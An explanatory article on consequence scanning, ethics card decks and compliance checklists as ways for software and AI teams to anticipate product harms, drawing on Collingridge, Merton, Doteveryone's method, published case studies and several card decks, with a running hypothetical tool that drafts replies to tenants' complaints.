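# Consequence scanning, ethics cards and compliance checklists in AI development

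## Why developers are asked to foresee consequences

Consequence scanning and ethics cards are workshop methods for people who build software, including AI systems. While the design can still change, a product team works through prompts about how the product might affect its users and people who never chose to use it. In consequence scanning, from the British think tank Doteveryone, the prompts are three questions that the team discusses in a meeting, while in ethics cards they are printed on a deck of cards.

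The argument for considering consequences early goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to change, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

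Technologies are hard to change at the later stage because they have become entrenched. After a technology spreads, other technologies come to depend on it, and it then keeps to its path like a train on a track, as Liebert and Schmidt put it in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). This happens in software even though the code itself stays easy to edit. A bank that adds an automatic score to its loan program can remove it the same week. Three years later, branch staff have stopped assessing applicants themselves, the bank's reports quote the score, and two other products read it from the database. Deleting the score still takes a minute, but the staff, reports and other products now depend on it.

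Liebert and Schmidt also remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for AI products because a team can be early and late at once. A team that starts work on a chatbot today can still change its design, but the chatbot will rely on a kind of model that millions of people already use. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, which raises the chance that systems become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

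*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma, which are to keep rules flexible enough to follow events or to try to predict earlier. Consequence scanning and ethics cards take the second approach. Collingridge mostly favoured flexibility. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his book include keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy when a decision turns out wrong. So the workshop methods share his view of the problem more than his remedies. They are closer to responsible innovation, a later movement in research policy whose proponents ask scientists and companies to anticipate effects by exploring possibilities rather than making predictions.

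### Why people miss the effects of what they do

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five causes for why people's deliberate actions have effects they did not expect. All five occur in software.

The most obvious reason developers fail to foresee consequences is that they lack knowledge that would have warned them. Sometimes nobody has that knowledge, and sometimes finding out would take more time than they can spare. In *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) mention a case that fits, in which accessibility features in operating systems created security holes for attackers to exploit. An engineer who knows assistive software well may not know much about attackers.

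Error, by contrast, means misjudging information that people already have. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A team makes this mistake when it trains a fraud filter on last year's transactions but fraudsters have since changed their methods.

Merton also described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider anything beyond it. A team with a quarterly target for viewing time may tune its video recommendations to meet the target without asking what a fourteen-year-old will end up watching. Basic values can have a similar effect, though the motive is nobler. A developer who believes research code should be open may post a face-recognition program that anyone can download, including stalkers, because the principle seems to settle the matter.

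Merton's last cause of unanticipated consequences is that making a prediction public can change people's behavior so that the prediction no longer comes true. For example, if a navigation app forecasts that a side street will be clear, a few thousand drivers see the forecast and take that street, which causes a traffic jam.

A meeting can do more about some of these causes than others. It cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, but it can let colleagues share what each of them knows. It has a decent chance against immediacy of interest, since it only needs to put a different question on the agenda for an hour. An effect can also be unintended but still anticipated. The makers of a delivery app, for example, may know that it will put more vans on residential streets without intending that. A meeting can make the team aware of an effect that nobody anticipated, but preventing it takes a further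 decision.

### Where a pause fits into the work

The cost of that decision depends on when it is made. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, divides the life of an AI system into seven phases: planning and design, data collection and management, model building and tuning, verification and validation, deployment, operations and monitoring, and real-world performance evaluation.

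Suppose a team is building a tool that drafts replies to tenants' complaints for a housing company. During planning, the team decides what the tool is for, whom it answers and what it may promise. It then gathers old complaints and the replies that staff sent, adjusts a model until the drafts look right, and tests the model on complaints it has not seen. After launch, the team watches for faults and checks whether tenants actually get their repairs. Suppose someone asks whether the tool should ever be allowed to refuse a repair. During planning, the team can settle this in a conversation. If the question comes up after the team has trained the model on forty thousand old replies, many of them refusals, the team may need new data and another round of training. If it comes up after launch, some tenants will also have already received refusals.

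*Audience* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends that risk work ideally start with planning and design and continue through the whole life of the system. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* includes in the design work writing down the system's concept, objectives, underlying assumptions and context, all of which an early discussion can still change. The many teams that build on another company's model cannot change the choice of training data, but they can still decide what to use the model for, what it may do without a human check, and whether to use it at all.

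Within these phases, many software teams use Scrum, a method that Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland define in *The 2020 Scrum Guide*. The team works in sprints, fixed periods of a month or less, often two weeks, and completes a planned batch of work in each. The work comes from the backlog, an ordered list of everything the product needs. One person, the product owner, decides the order, and anyone else who wants to change the list has to convince them.

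A sprint opens with a planning meeting, where the team picks items from the top of the backlog. A fifteen-minute daily meeting keeps the work on course. The sprint ends with a review, where the team shows the result to stakeholders, and a retrospective, where it discusses how the work went. A team could pause for reflection before the first sprint, when the concept is still open, or during any of the longer meetings. A worry raised in sprint planning can become a task that same day. In the review it may come too late, because Schwaber and Sutherland allow a team to deliver finished work before the review and do not want the review to serve as a gate. The retrospective is mainly about how the team works together, so someone would have to bring up effects on outsiders. Wherever the pause falls, the backlog is the team's only source of work, so a concern that never becomes a backlog item is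 in practice dropped.

Scrum also contains an implicit objection to foresight. Schwaber and Sutherland write that "only what has already happened may be used for forward-looking decision making". They are discussing forecasts of a team's progress, but the same approach applies throughout Scrum, where teams build a little, look at it and correct it. This is quite close to Collingridge's own preference for small, correctable steps, and a developer could reasonably ask why anyone should speculate about harms when the team can fix them two weeks after they appear. But that works only if a harm appears soon, and to somebody the team listens to. A tenant who is wrongly refused and gives up will not be at the sprint review to report the error. Some harms also build up over years, and a later sprint cannot undo others, such as a leak of private letters.

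### From principles to kits

Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations had already issued many statements of AI principles, which largely agreed that AI should benefit people, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be fair and be explainable. According to *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025), these statements had limited effect on how people wrote software, partly because their language was abstract and they lacked practical guidance. For example, the team with the complaints tool may agree that the tool should be fair, but they cannot work out from that principle alone whether a tenant who writes in broken English should get the standard reply, a simpler one, or a phone call from a person.

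Researchers responded with what they called a move "from what to how". Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted 106 existing methods and tools by the principle each one served and the stage of development it suited, and judged that the vast majority were severely limited in how easily their intended users could use them. Hladikova and colleagues later built a tool from that collection and asked people at autonomous-driving companies about it. Only nine responded, and their comments included requests for more detail, precise instructions and examples.

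Practical kits multiplied at around the same time. Urquhart and Craigon's *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), which presents a card deck of their own, lists a data ethics canvas from 2019, an "ethical stack" from 2020, and card decks from 2018 and 2019 on responsible research, algorithmic fairness and services in the gig economy. The list also includes a 1975 deck for creative blocks, so cards were not new, and any list compiled in 2020 will lean towards recent work. Still, there were reasons for a surge. Urquhart and Craigon point out that European and British policy had begun to target the people who design systems. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, required "data protection by design" from 2018, and the British government proposed similar ideas for connected devices and online safety. Developers now had duties as well as principles, and wanted tools they could use in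 meetings.

Three terms help to sort the kits. An anticipatory exercise is a structured session in which a product team tries to foresee the effects of what it is building; consequence scanning and ethics cards are examples. A compliance checklist is a fixed list of items that a team must answer or satisfy to meet a company rule, a standard or a law. An impact assessment is a document that records a system's expected effects and the planned safeguards, usually for a reviewer.

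### The case in four premises

A company that pays eight people to spend an afternoon on an anticipatory exercise presumably wants a better product at the end of it. For the afternoon to have that result, four things have to be true:

1. The team can foresee a useful part of the product's consequences.
2. A structured exercise makes the team foresee more than it would have foreseen anyway.
3. The members can say what they see.
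4. Someone with authority acts on it.

A hypothetical example shows how many harms can go unaddressed even when a team does the exercise. Suppose a product will cause twenty distinct harms, and the team knows enough to foresee ten of them. The exercise raises the number they notice from four to seven. They mention two of the extra three aloud, and the product owner makes room for one mitigation, a change to prevent or reduce a harm. The exercise has then led to action on one harm in twenty, which may still be worthwhile if that harm was the worst. But a researcher who counted only the harms the team noticed would report a rise from four to seven, which doesn't measure the effect on the product.

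Collingridge's work is difficult to use as support for the claim that teams can foresee enough. Liebert and Schmidt quote a line from his 1980 book: "The future development of the technology cannot be foreseen in any detail". A defender of the claim can answer that a product team does not need detail, and is asking about one product over the next year or two rather than a technology over decades. Genus and Stirling find some support for this answer in Collingridge, since knowledge of similar past decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes even where people know little about the new technology. But hindsight makes foresight look easier than it is. Pang and Reinecke mention research prototypes meant to help scientists, which met strong resistance from other researchers because the models could not distinguish truth from falsehood. It is easy to say now that the developers should have foreseen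 this, but much harder to say which of the twenty other worries they might have listed would have come to nothing.

Foresight also depends on who holds the relevant knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes the difficulty to scattered knowledge, which leaves no single person with what they need to act. Team meetings can bring that knowledge together if team members hold it, but not if it lies with tenants or the staff who read complaints.

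The claim that structure helps people foresee consequences is a comparison with what they would foresee without it. A session that ends with forty sticky notes may look productive even if the participants already knew most of what they wrote or would have thought of it over lunch. Prompts are meant to move people off the subject they were already thinking about, and Merton's "immediacy" is a reason to want this. Pang and Reinecke add that anticipating consequences is a creative task, so examples, templates and instructions should help with it as they do with other creative tasks. But a prompt about privacy directs the whole group towards privacy, and the harm may be somewhere else.

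Developers who notice a problem may not speak up about it. A junior engineer may see clearly that the complaints tool will turn away the tenants who most need help, and also know that their manager promised the tool to a client last month. A good facilitator or an anonymous note can make it easier to raise the problem, but the manager still writes the engineer's performance review.

Last, somebody has to act, and in a Scrum team that is usually the product owner, whose job is to maximise the value of the product. The product owner has to weigh a mitigation against features that customers have asked for. A small one, such as adding a line that tells tenants how to reach a person, may get into the backlog without much argument. If the mitigation means dropping automatic refusals that the company has already sold to a client, the decision probably belongs to someone above the product owner who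 did not attend the session or see the notes from it.

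## Consequence scanning step by step

The think tank Doteveryone released consequence scanning in spring 2019 as part of TechTransformed, its programme of free methods for organisations that build technology. Samantha Brown, who managed TechTransformed, and Rachel Coldicutt, Doteveryone's chief executive, introduced the method to business readers in *Agile Approach to Designing for Consequences* (2019).

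Doteveryone gave its reasons in *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), a post on the website of Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre. After a year of research, Doteveryone's staff believed that many practitioners could already recognise problems in what they were making but had no set time or method for raising them. If that is right, the meeting helps mainly by giving people a chance to speak, and only secondarily by helping them notice more problems.

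Soon afterwards, Doteveryone announced in *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020) that it was closing because debate about the effects of technology had become mainstream and other organisations could carry on the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, agreed to keep Doteveryone's research public. The Open Data Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on the responsible use of data, took over the TechTransformed materials and planned to offer training in them.

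The Open Data Institute has since turned the method into a web tool, *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE)*. Users identify consequences, determine risks and plan actions, then download a risk register, which lists the risks and planned responses. Members can also ask an AI model for suggestions, which the institute tells them to check carefully. The register brings the method closer to an impact assessment. A free account covers one assessment and excludes the collaboration features, so a method that began as a team meeting can now be a form that one person fills in, unless colleagues work at the same screen.

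### A session from start to finish

Doteveryone's kit contains a manual, case studies, prompts and a one-page running order. According to Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning*, a team needs little material or preparation to hold the meeting, and no expertise. Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning* describes a later workshop in which Brown advised teams never to go beyond 45 minutes to an hour.

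Consequence scanning calls for a longer invitation list than most software meetings. In the Digital Catapult post, Doteveryone recommends inviting the core team, researchers and designers who can speak for users, colleagues from security and risk, people from sales or customer service, and someone from policy or corporate responsibility. A small start-up can ask friends and peers. Murray Design Playbook's *Consequence Scanning*, a guide based on Doteveryone's method, adds people "who can make decisions that stick". For the tool that drafts replies to tenants' complaints, the participants might be the product owner, two engineers, a designer, a security specialist and somebody from the call centre.

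Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* divides the session into an ideation phase and an action phase. Someone first explains what the team is scanning and posts the intended consequences. For the complaints tool, these might include tenants getting an answer the same day and staff spending less time typing. Everyone then works quietly on the first question: "What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature?"

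Writing in silence keeps the most senior person from setting the subject. A junior engineer who expects the tool to turn away tenants who need help can write that down before the manager has spoken. This protection is limited because the notes go up on a wall, where colleagues may well recognise the handwriting.

Participants next put up their notes and group the similar ones, which designers call affinity sorting. They then have a second quiet period to add ideas prompted by the other notes. The call-centre worker's note about tenants who ring three times about the same leak may remind an engineer that the tool treats each complaint as new.

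The kit's prompts are meant to help participants consider consequences for people other than the user. The first version, Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences Prompts* (2019), gave real examples for each of six categories, such as cheap smartphones whose weaker security left poorer owners exposed. Some of the examples were harmless or even welcome, such as classical musicians reading their scores from tablets. The second version, Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology* (2020), revised the categories and replaced the examples with a list of causes for each. The table below pairs each category with one of its causes and a hypothetical question about the complaints tool.

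| Category in the 2020 prompts | One of the causes | Question a team might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance in the benefits of technology | Digital divide | Do tenants who can only telephone now wait longer than those who write? |
| Unforeseen uses | Uses not imagined | Could a manager use the complaint records to pick out "difficult" tenants? |
| Erosion of trust | Lack of reliability | What happens after the tool promises a repair that nobody has booked? |
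| Changes in norms and behaviours | Design incentives that change behaviour | Will tenants learn to exaggerate because mild complaints get a standard reply? |
| Displacement and societal shifts | Automation of functions, jobs or sectors | Who will notice that six flats in one block all have damp, once staff stop reading the letters? |
| Impact on the environment | Energy and resources to use tech | Does a complaint about a light bulb need a large model? |

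The cause in the middle column is only a starting point. Somebody still has to know that staff currently spot patterns of damp by reading letters, because the prompt about automation doesn't include that fact.

In the action phase, the team sorts the consequences by what it can do about them. It can act directly on some, for example by adding a telephone number to every reply. It can influence others through people outside the room. The rest are beyond its control, so it can only monitor them. Brown described all three as forms of responsibility, with monitoring as a responsibility to learn more.

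The team finishes sorting before it takes up the second question, "What are the positive consequences we want to focus on?", and the third, "What are the consequences we want to mitigate?" The participants answer by sticking dots on the notes, all voting at once. They then take the consequences they can act on and discuss what these mean for the product, look for quick wins and assign responsibilities.

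Doteveryone treats the written log as the main product of the meeting. The team records its answers, assigns each action to someone and adds the actions to its backlog or planning sessions. In the complaints example, the log might contain "tenants with poor English get refusals they cannot follow", a designer's name, and a task to test the replies with ten such tenants. Without the task, the team would probably record the problem but not act on it.

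Sorting can leave the worst consequence with less attention than the easiest one to fix, and Doteveryone's running order does little to prevent this. The team decides for itself what it controls, and the closing discussion concentrates on the consequences it can act on. If the company has already sold automatic refusals to a client, the team may in good faith file them under "influence" and spend the remaining ten minutes on the telephone number. A facilitator could guard against this by holding the vote on severity before the sorting, or by requiring a named person for every item under "influence" as well.

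### When to run it

Doteveryone tells teams to hold the session when they first conceive a product, when they plan its roadmap (the order in which they will build things over the coming months), and when they create a feature. It recommends starting early partly because people criticise an idea more freely before they have put work into it and become attached to it.

Two teams that used the method had a different view of the first point. The designers of GOV.UK Forms, a British government service for making online forms, wrote in *Consequence scanning* (2023) that the exercise was not much use for new and undefined ideas and worked best once the team understood the scope. The civic technology charity mySociety similarly warns in *What is consequence scanning?* that a session held too early produces very general consequences, or lets people bring in their own assumptions and focus on the wrong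 things.

This is the Collingridge dilemma for a single product. "A tool that answers tenants" is easy to change but gives a team little to scan. "A tool that refuses repairs under £50 without a human check" gives it plenty, but by then somebody may have promised the refusals. Doteveryone's three points fit what the two teams learned if a team treats the session at conception as a rough first pass and repeats it when the features are specific. Brown went further and recommended a new scan whenever the team makes a decision or its idea shifts, but few teams would keep that up when each scan takes eight people an hour.

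### What teams have done with it

The GOV.UK Forms team has published the fullest account of a working session. The team was preparing to open its platform to more users across government and wanted to know what might go wrong. Two facilitators ran a one-hour workshop with product team members from different disciplines. Beforehand, they sent broad questions and set up an online whiteboard so that colleagues who could not attend could contribute. The prompts were specific to the product and included who would be accountable when something went wrong and who might not benefit from the change.

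Participants wrote notes on their own, read one another's, grouped them and sorted them by whether the team could act on, influence or monitor them. They then separated the positive consequences from those to mitigate, and found that some belonged in both groups. They voted to identify the riskiest outcomes. Afterwards the team ordered the themes into now, next and later, and wrote action tickets. The concerns therefore reached the team's planned work, but the account does not list the tickets or report whether anyone completed them. The designers found the one-hour session crowded and suggested splitting it into several workshops to leave more time for discussion.

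mySociety used consequence scanning on a more delicate product. Its business for local councils, SocietyWorks, was developing a tool with Hackney Council in London through which residents could report noise. Some noise reports are also complaints about antisocial behaviour, and SocietyWorks' *Better noise reports* (2020) names the danger that the tool could stigmatise vulnerable people and families. A faster online service could make this worse.

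A designer named Martin ran workshops with SocietyWorks' contacts at the council in September 2020. The workshops included a consequence scan, in which the group considered good and bad effects from the viewpoints of council staff, citizens and the wider community. Martin then wrote up the workshops and made recommendations to the council. According to SocietyWorks' *Noise sprint notes* (2020), the company went ahead with ordinary noise reports while it examined antisocial behaviour separately, and Martin planned further conversations with the council's noise enforcement team. SocietyWorks extended its early research into the antisocial behaviour reports and built a first version of the noise tool for Hackney to test.

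These were sensible decisions, but they are weak evidence that the scan helped. SocietyWorks remarks that Hackney's staff were already well aware of the risks, and neither post lists the consequences that the scan raised or a mitigation that came from it. The extra research may have followed from what the council knew before the scan. Martin thought people could find out only so much by talking, and wanted users to try an early version as soon as possible. Such a trial would show whether a resident can file a report, but would be less likely to show how the report affects the family next door.

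mySociety also demonstrated the method at LocalGovCamp, an event for people in local government, with a fictional app for reporting other people's bad parking. It published a video of the exercise. Since nobody was going to build the app, the session could teach the method but could not show whether a team acts on the results.

mySociety had learned the method from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport and cities that had customised it. The version that mySociety describes asks for intended consequences in three groups: for the organisation, for users and for the wider community. It turns the six categories of the 2019 prompts into questions, for example whether private companies might use a public service for profit. It also adds causal mapping, in which the group draws links between consequences to find where one mitigation would prevent several harms. In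 the complaints tool, a wrong refusal might lead to repeated calls, a longer queue and an untreated leak, so the team would do better to work on the refusals than on the queue. mySociety does not say which of these changes Connected Places Catapult made and which are its own.

The American software company Salesforce also uses consequence scanning, in sessions of 45, 60 or 90 minutes, according to its *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*. Salesforce says the purpose is "productive friction", meaning checkpoints where people pause during development. One prompt is to consider how communities would be affected if everyone in the world did the same thing. This is a good question for a product that seems harmless at small scale, such as a tool that lets one landlord answer complaints without reading them.

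Salesforce also changed the procedure. In its *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, participants list intended consequences before they arrive, and the facilitator places them in a four-box grid that separates intended from unintended consequences and positive ones from those that need mitigation. The grid includes a box for intended effects that are harmful, which a team could easily overlook if it took "unintended" to mean "bad". Salesforce recommends scanning one feature at a time. It also moves priority-setting to a separate meeting, where product managers and other leaders fit the recommendations into existing plans.

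mySociety makes a similar separation, since it wants the group to concentrate on identifying consequences and to discuss mitigations only where that seems important. There is a good reason for this, because people who start solving the first problem they see may never reach the fifth. But the call-centre worker who raised the problem may not be at the later meeting, and a product manager who has forty other requests can settle it with nobody there to object. Doteveryone's original running order at least has the group assign responsibility before it leaves the room.

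### What practitioners report

Most of the evidence about consequence scanning comes from people who run or promote it. Three months after the release, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* quoted a chief executive who credited the method with highlighting future issues and improving how the team worked together. It also quoted an anonymous survey respondent who could see how the exercise "would engage" product teams. Only the first comment reports experience, and neither mentions a product that changed. The accounts from GOV.UK Forms and SocietyWorks are more useful because they describe what the teams did next, although they don't include a later check on the product either.

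Kevin Rigotti's doctoral research, *A Method for Anticipation of Undesirable Interactions in Software* (2023), gives a more independent view of whether designers want such a method. Rigotti held workshops and interviews with user experience practitioners, the designers who study how people use a product. He asked about discovery, the early stage when designers work out what users need. The practitioners saw some need to anticipate problems, but they used no method for it at that stage and relied on usability testing later. Rigotti found that they were interested in consequence scanning, which differed from their current practice and which he associates with a more risk-averse outlook. He interviewed only six people, and the practitioners' interest does not show how well the method works.

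He also built an alternative, Jeopardy Analysis. A team starts with an ethical property that the design should preserve and considers how users might lose it, rather than starting with the product and considering what might follow, as in consequence scanning. Rigotti supplied four general properties: equity, agency, proportionality and accountability. For the complaints tool, a team might turn agency into "a tenant can challenge any refusal", then look for ways tenants could lose that ability, such as a reply that gives no reason, an appeal form that works only in English, or a refusal that closes the case automatically.

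Rigotti tested Jeopardy Analysis in remote workshops, where practitioners applied it to unfamiliar scenarios, including a university website that personalises its content. It helped them challenge assumptions, but they found it strange and difficult to frame a design problem in ethical terms. They also found the four properties too abstract, so Rigotti concluded that teams would need to tailor them to their own field. The participants thought they could use the method alone after more practice. Because Rigotti evaluated the method by itself, the results do not show whether it finds more than a consequence scan would. They do suggest that consequence scanning is easier to begin, because anyone can say what might happen, but that starting from a property gives a team something definite to protect, if it can first agree on what the property means.

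### Who is missing from the room

Almost everyone on Doteveryone's invitation list works for the organisation that makes the product. Even the "user representatives" are colleagues from research and design. Participants in the GOV.UK Forms workshop came from the product team, and the Hackney workshops included council staff, who could consider a citizen's viewpoint without having lived it. Such a team may misjudge how bad a harm is, or miss one that would be obvious to the people affected.

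Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't require this. mySociety says service users and the officers who run the service should ideally take part, and the Murray Design Playbook suggests inviting a client's real users. This would be fairly easy for the complaints tool, because the company could pay three tenants for an afternoon. If one of them had received a refusal, the company would get most of the benefit.

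The reply works less well for people who never use the product. In the Hackney case, the user is the resident who reports the noise, but the person most at risk is the neighbour being reported. An invitation to "users and officers" would leave that neighbour out. A tenants' association or a family support worker could stand in, but the team would first have to realise that the neighbour was at risk, which is something the session was supposed to teach them. Outsiders may also make employees less frank. mySociety asks for a space where people can be honest about consequences, and an engineer may not want to describe the tool's error rate in front of three customers. Separate sessions for affected people and staff would probably work better than one joint meeting, but the method would then no longer fit in an hour.

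Inviting more diverse guests does not necessarily make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Doteveryone says that participants need no expertise, which makes the method easy to adopt but may leave a team with a list that any thoughtful person could have written. Brown's workshop gives some idea of what an untrained group produces. The attendees scanned an invented feature that let players of a children's game post photos of themselves with their high scores on social media. Their list included online predators, the need to moderate images, addictive behaviour, advertising, effects on schoolwork and the future use of a child's data.

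The list is decent for a short demonstration, and a company that had thought of none of it would have learned a lot, but most parents could have produced much of it. A privacy engineer might have added that a phone can store a photo's location, so a picture of a high score could reveal a home address. Removing the location before posting is an easy mitigation, and the group needed only one person who knew about the problem. Doteveryone's advice to invite security and risk colleagues therefore answers the objection better than its prompts do, at least for a company that employs such people.

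Examples from other products may help a team that has none of its own. *BLIP* (2024) presents an online catalogue of undesirable consequences of technology. In its first study, computer science researchers considered more consequences, and more varied ones, when they used the catalogue than when they relied on their own knowledge or an online search. The study measured only what people thought of, and the catalogue is much more detailed than a sheet with six headings. If the result carries over to consequence scanning, it supports the kit's case studies and the real examples in the 2019 prompts more than the bare causes that replaced those examples in 2020. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test comparing teams that follow the consequence scanning procedure with similar teams that spend the same hour discussing their product without it.

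## Ethics cards that prompt open discussion

Consequence scanning gives a team all its prompts at once, on a single sheet. An ethics deck puts each prompt on its own card, and the team discusses one card before turning over the next. Even if the wording is the same, a question is harder to skim when it is presented alone. Given a document with thirty questions, many people skim it, answer the easy ones and feel they have covered the subject.

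A card works best as a discussion prompt if it holds only one question. In *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023) asked a technologist on the autism spectrum to try their online deck. At one card the tester said "I'll skip because there are two questions", and later suggested that four or five lines was a good length.

A team can draw ethics cards at random or choose them. Everyday Ethics' *Envisioning Cards*, a page in an online collection of ethics methods, describes both approaches for the same deck. The team can draw a card, do its activity and draw another, or it can pick the cards that suit the project and display them where everyone can see them. If the team behind the tenants' complaints tool chooses, it may well pick privacy, because it has already talked to a lawyer and knows what to say. A random draw could raise a question about the next twenty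 years that nobody is ready to answer, but it could also waste ten minutes on a card that has little to do with housing. Random draws therefore seem more useful early on, when the team doesn't yet know what it is missing.

Cards can also affect who speaks. When a meeting reviews a document, anyone may comment, but often only the manager and two confident colleagues do. If everyone gets a card, the junior engineer has a turn too. Elsayed-Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which cards made serious topics easier to approach because people no longer had to raise the questions themselves. An engineer who asks who will lose their job may seem to be accusing the manager, but reading the question from a card when their turn comes makes that less likely.

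A facilitator could get much of the benefit of a card deck by cutting a checklist into strips, shuffling them and dealing them out.

### Four decks

The Envisioning Cards come from value sensitive design, an approach researchers developed in the 1990s to account for human values systematically throughout a design process. According to *About VSD*, from the University of Washington lab that makes the cards, designers should consider both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. They should also distinguish their own values from the stakeholders' values and from the values the technology explicitly supports. The makers of the complaints tool may value speed, while tenants mostly want someone to believe them about the damp. The approach combines conceptual work on who and what matters, empirical work with people, and technical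 work on the design itself, and a deck of cards helps mainly with the conceptual work.

The second edition of *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) combines two earlier sets into 42 cards in five suits: Stakeholders, Time, Values, Pervasiveness and Multi-lifespan. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) explains the four original suits. Stakeholders covers direct and indirect effects on people, Time long-term implications, Values effects on human values, and Pervasiveness what happens when a system spreads across places, cultures and populations. The Multi-lifespan suit, from 2018, is for problems that outlast one human life. For the complaints tool, a Pervasiveness card might lead the team to imagine every landlord in the city using it, so that a tenant who gets unfair refusals cannot escape them by moving.

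The deck is free as a PDF and costs $21 in print, and its activities take between 3 and 15 minutes, according to *Envision values envision value sensitive design* (2021), a post from the European Society for Engineering Education (SEFI). But the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that the cards are hard to scale to large groups or complex systems. In a group of thirty, for example, most people would only listen to the one conversation a card starts.

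*The Tarot Cards of Tech*, made by the design firm Artefact, has a lighter tone. Its twelve cards have names such as The Siren and The Big Bad Wolf, and each has a main question and a few smaller ones. The Smash Hit's main question is "What happens when 100 million people use your product?" A housing company with nine thousand tenants will never have that many users, but the exaggeration can make a small error rate look serious. If the tool wrongly refuses one request in two hundred, 100 million people making one request each would receive half a million wrong refusals.

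The Forgotten begins with "When you picture your user base, who is excluded?" and continues with what the product would be like for those people. The complaints team may have been picturing someone typing on a phone, and now has to consider an 80-year-old man who has never sent an email. Neither card names a value, so the players must say for themselves what is wrong with the outcome they imagine. The deck is also meant to reveal benefits. With The Service Dog, for example, a team imagines its product devoted entirely to an underserved population.

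*AI & Ethics* (2019), a card deck that the design consultancy IDEO made specifically for data-driven products, describes four principles and ten team activities. The principles are that data is not truth, that designers should not presume AI is desirable, that they should respect privacy and the collective good, and that unintended consequences are opportunities for design. IDEO intends the activities to start conversations about ethics throughout the design process.

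IDEO's *AI needs an ethical compass* traces the deck to a conversation in a bar. A design researcher, a business designer and a data scientist had begun a project for a medical-liability insurer that wanted to make patients safer by learning from past incidents. They worried that the work might raise doctors' premiums, and that doctors might then stop reporting incidents.

A team could apply the first principle, that data is not truth, to this case. It would first ask how an incident gets into the data, and find that a doctor reports it. It would then ask who gains if the report is missing, and find that the same doctor does once reports raise premiums. Finally, it would ask what the data would show after a year. Reported incidents would fall, and the insurer would see an improvement exactly where doctors had stopped reporting. The team might then propose that the insurer not use incident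 reports to set premiums.

IDEO's fourth principle is to treat an unexpected effect as the start of the next version. This is less convincing as general advice, because it works much better for a confusing reply to a tenant than for a leak of private letters.

Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* explains that players of its Judgment Call game write product reviews in the role of a stakeholder, describing the product's effects and harms. According to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, the team first picks a real or fictional product and lists its direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. Players then draw cards that include a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, write a review to fit them, and share it for discussion.

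Suppose a player on the complaints team draws the cards "two stars", "tenant's daughter" and "transparency". Writing as the daughter, she might say that her mother brings her every letter from the landlord to translate, that the latest refused a repair without giving a reason, and that she spent her lunch break on hold trying to find out why. Another player might draw five stars and have to work out who would be delighted with the product, which could be someone it shouldn't please. IoF2020's *Review Break*, an adaptation for smart farming, points out that a five-star review from a hacker means the system is easy to hack. The adapted game takes three to eight players 60 to 90 minutes, and its rules suggest giving the finished reviews to whoever is responsible for developing the product further.

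The game Judgment Call came from Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft eliminated that team in March 2023 but kept a separate office that sets its AI rules. The game's materials can still be used, but product teams lost the colleagues most likely to run it for them. There is little public record of the game's use. OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the game but lists no use cases.

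Other decks, such as Moral-IT and ECCOLA, build the cards into a longer working procedure.

### Five workshops on taking turns

Elsayed-Ali and colleagues wanted to know how to design a card tool that helps technologists reflect on the wider effects of their work. They had seen senior people dominate earlier workshops and hoped that software that assigned the questions would reduce this. Their Responsible and Inclusive Cards now contain 106 questions in four suits: history, stakeholders, impact and outcomes, and practices and actions. The questions are also divided into four phases, which begin with general questions about a project's aims and end with questions about preventing harm.

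Five teams with 21 members between them tried successive versions of the cards at a multinational technology company. Each team met by video for about an hour, playing for 45 minutes and discussing the tool as a group for 15. One volunteer shared a screen and drew the cards, and the researchers mostly did not intervene. They recorded and transcribed the sessions, then looked for recurring benefits and tensions in what people said.

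| Workshop | Team | People | Cards discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client-focused design team, Brazil | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Client-focused team, Brazil | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Project managers, United States | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Senior researchers, United States | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | Accessibility specialists, United States | 4 | 9 |

All five teams found gaps in their own work. The first noticed that it gave English slides to audiences who could not read them, and a member said the team would now translate them. The fifth realised that its web page sent people to other contacts who might send them back, and that a deaf person could be given a phone number. Its members agreed to raise this with the larger team, and one suggested adding a field to their system so that users could agree to a follow-up conversation. The ideas are specific and useful, but the researchers did not check later whether anyone carried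 them out.

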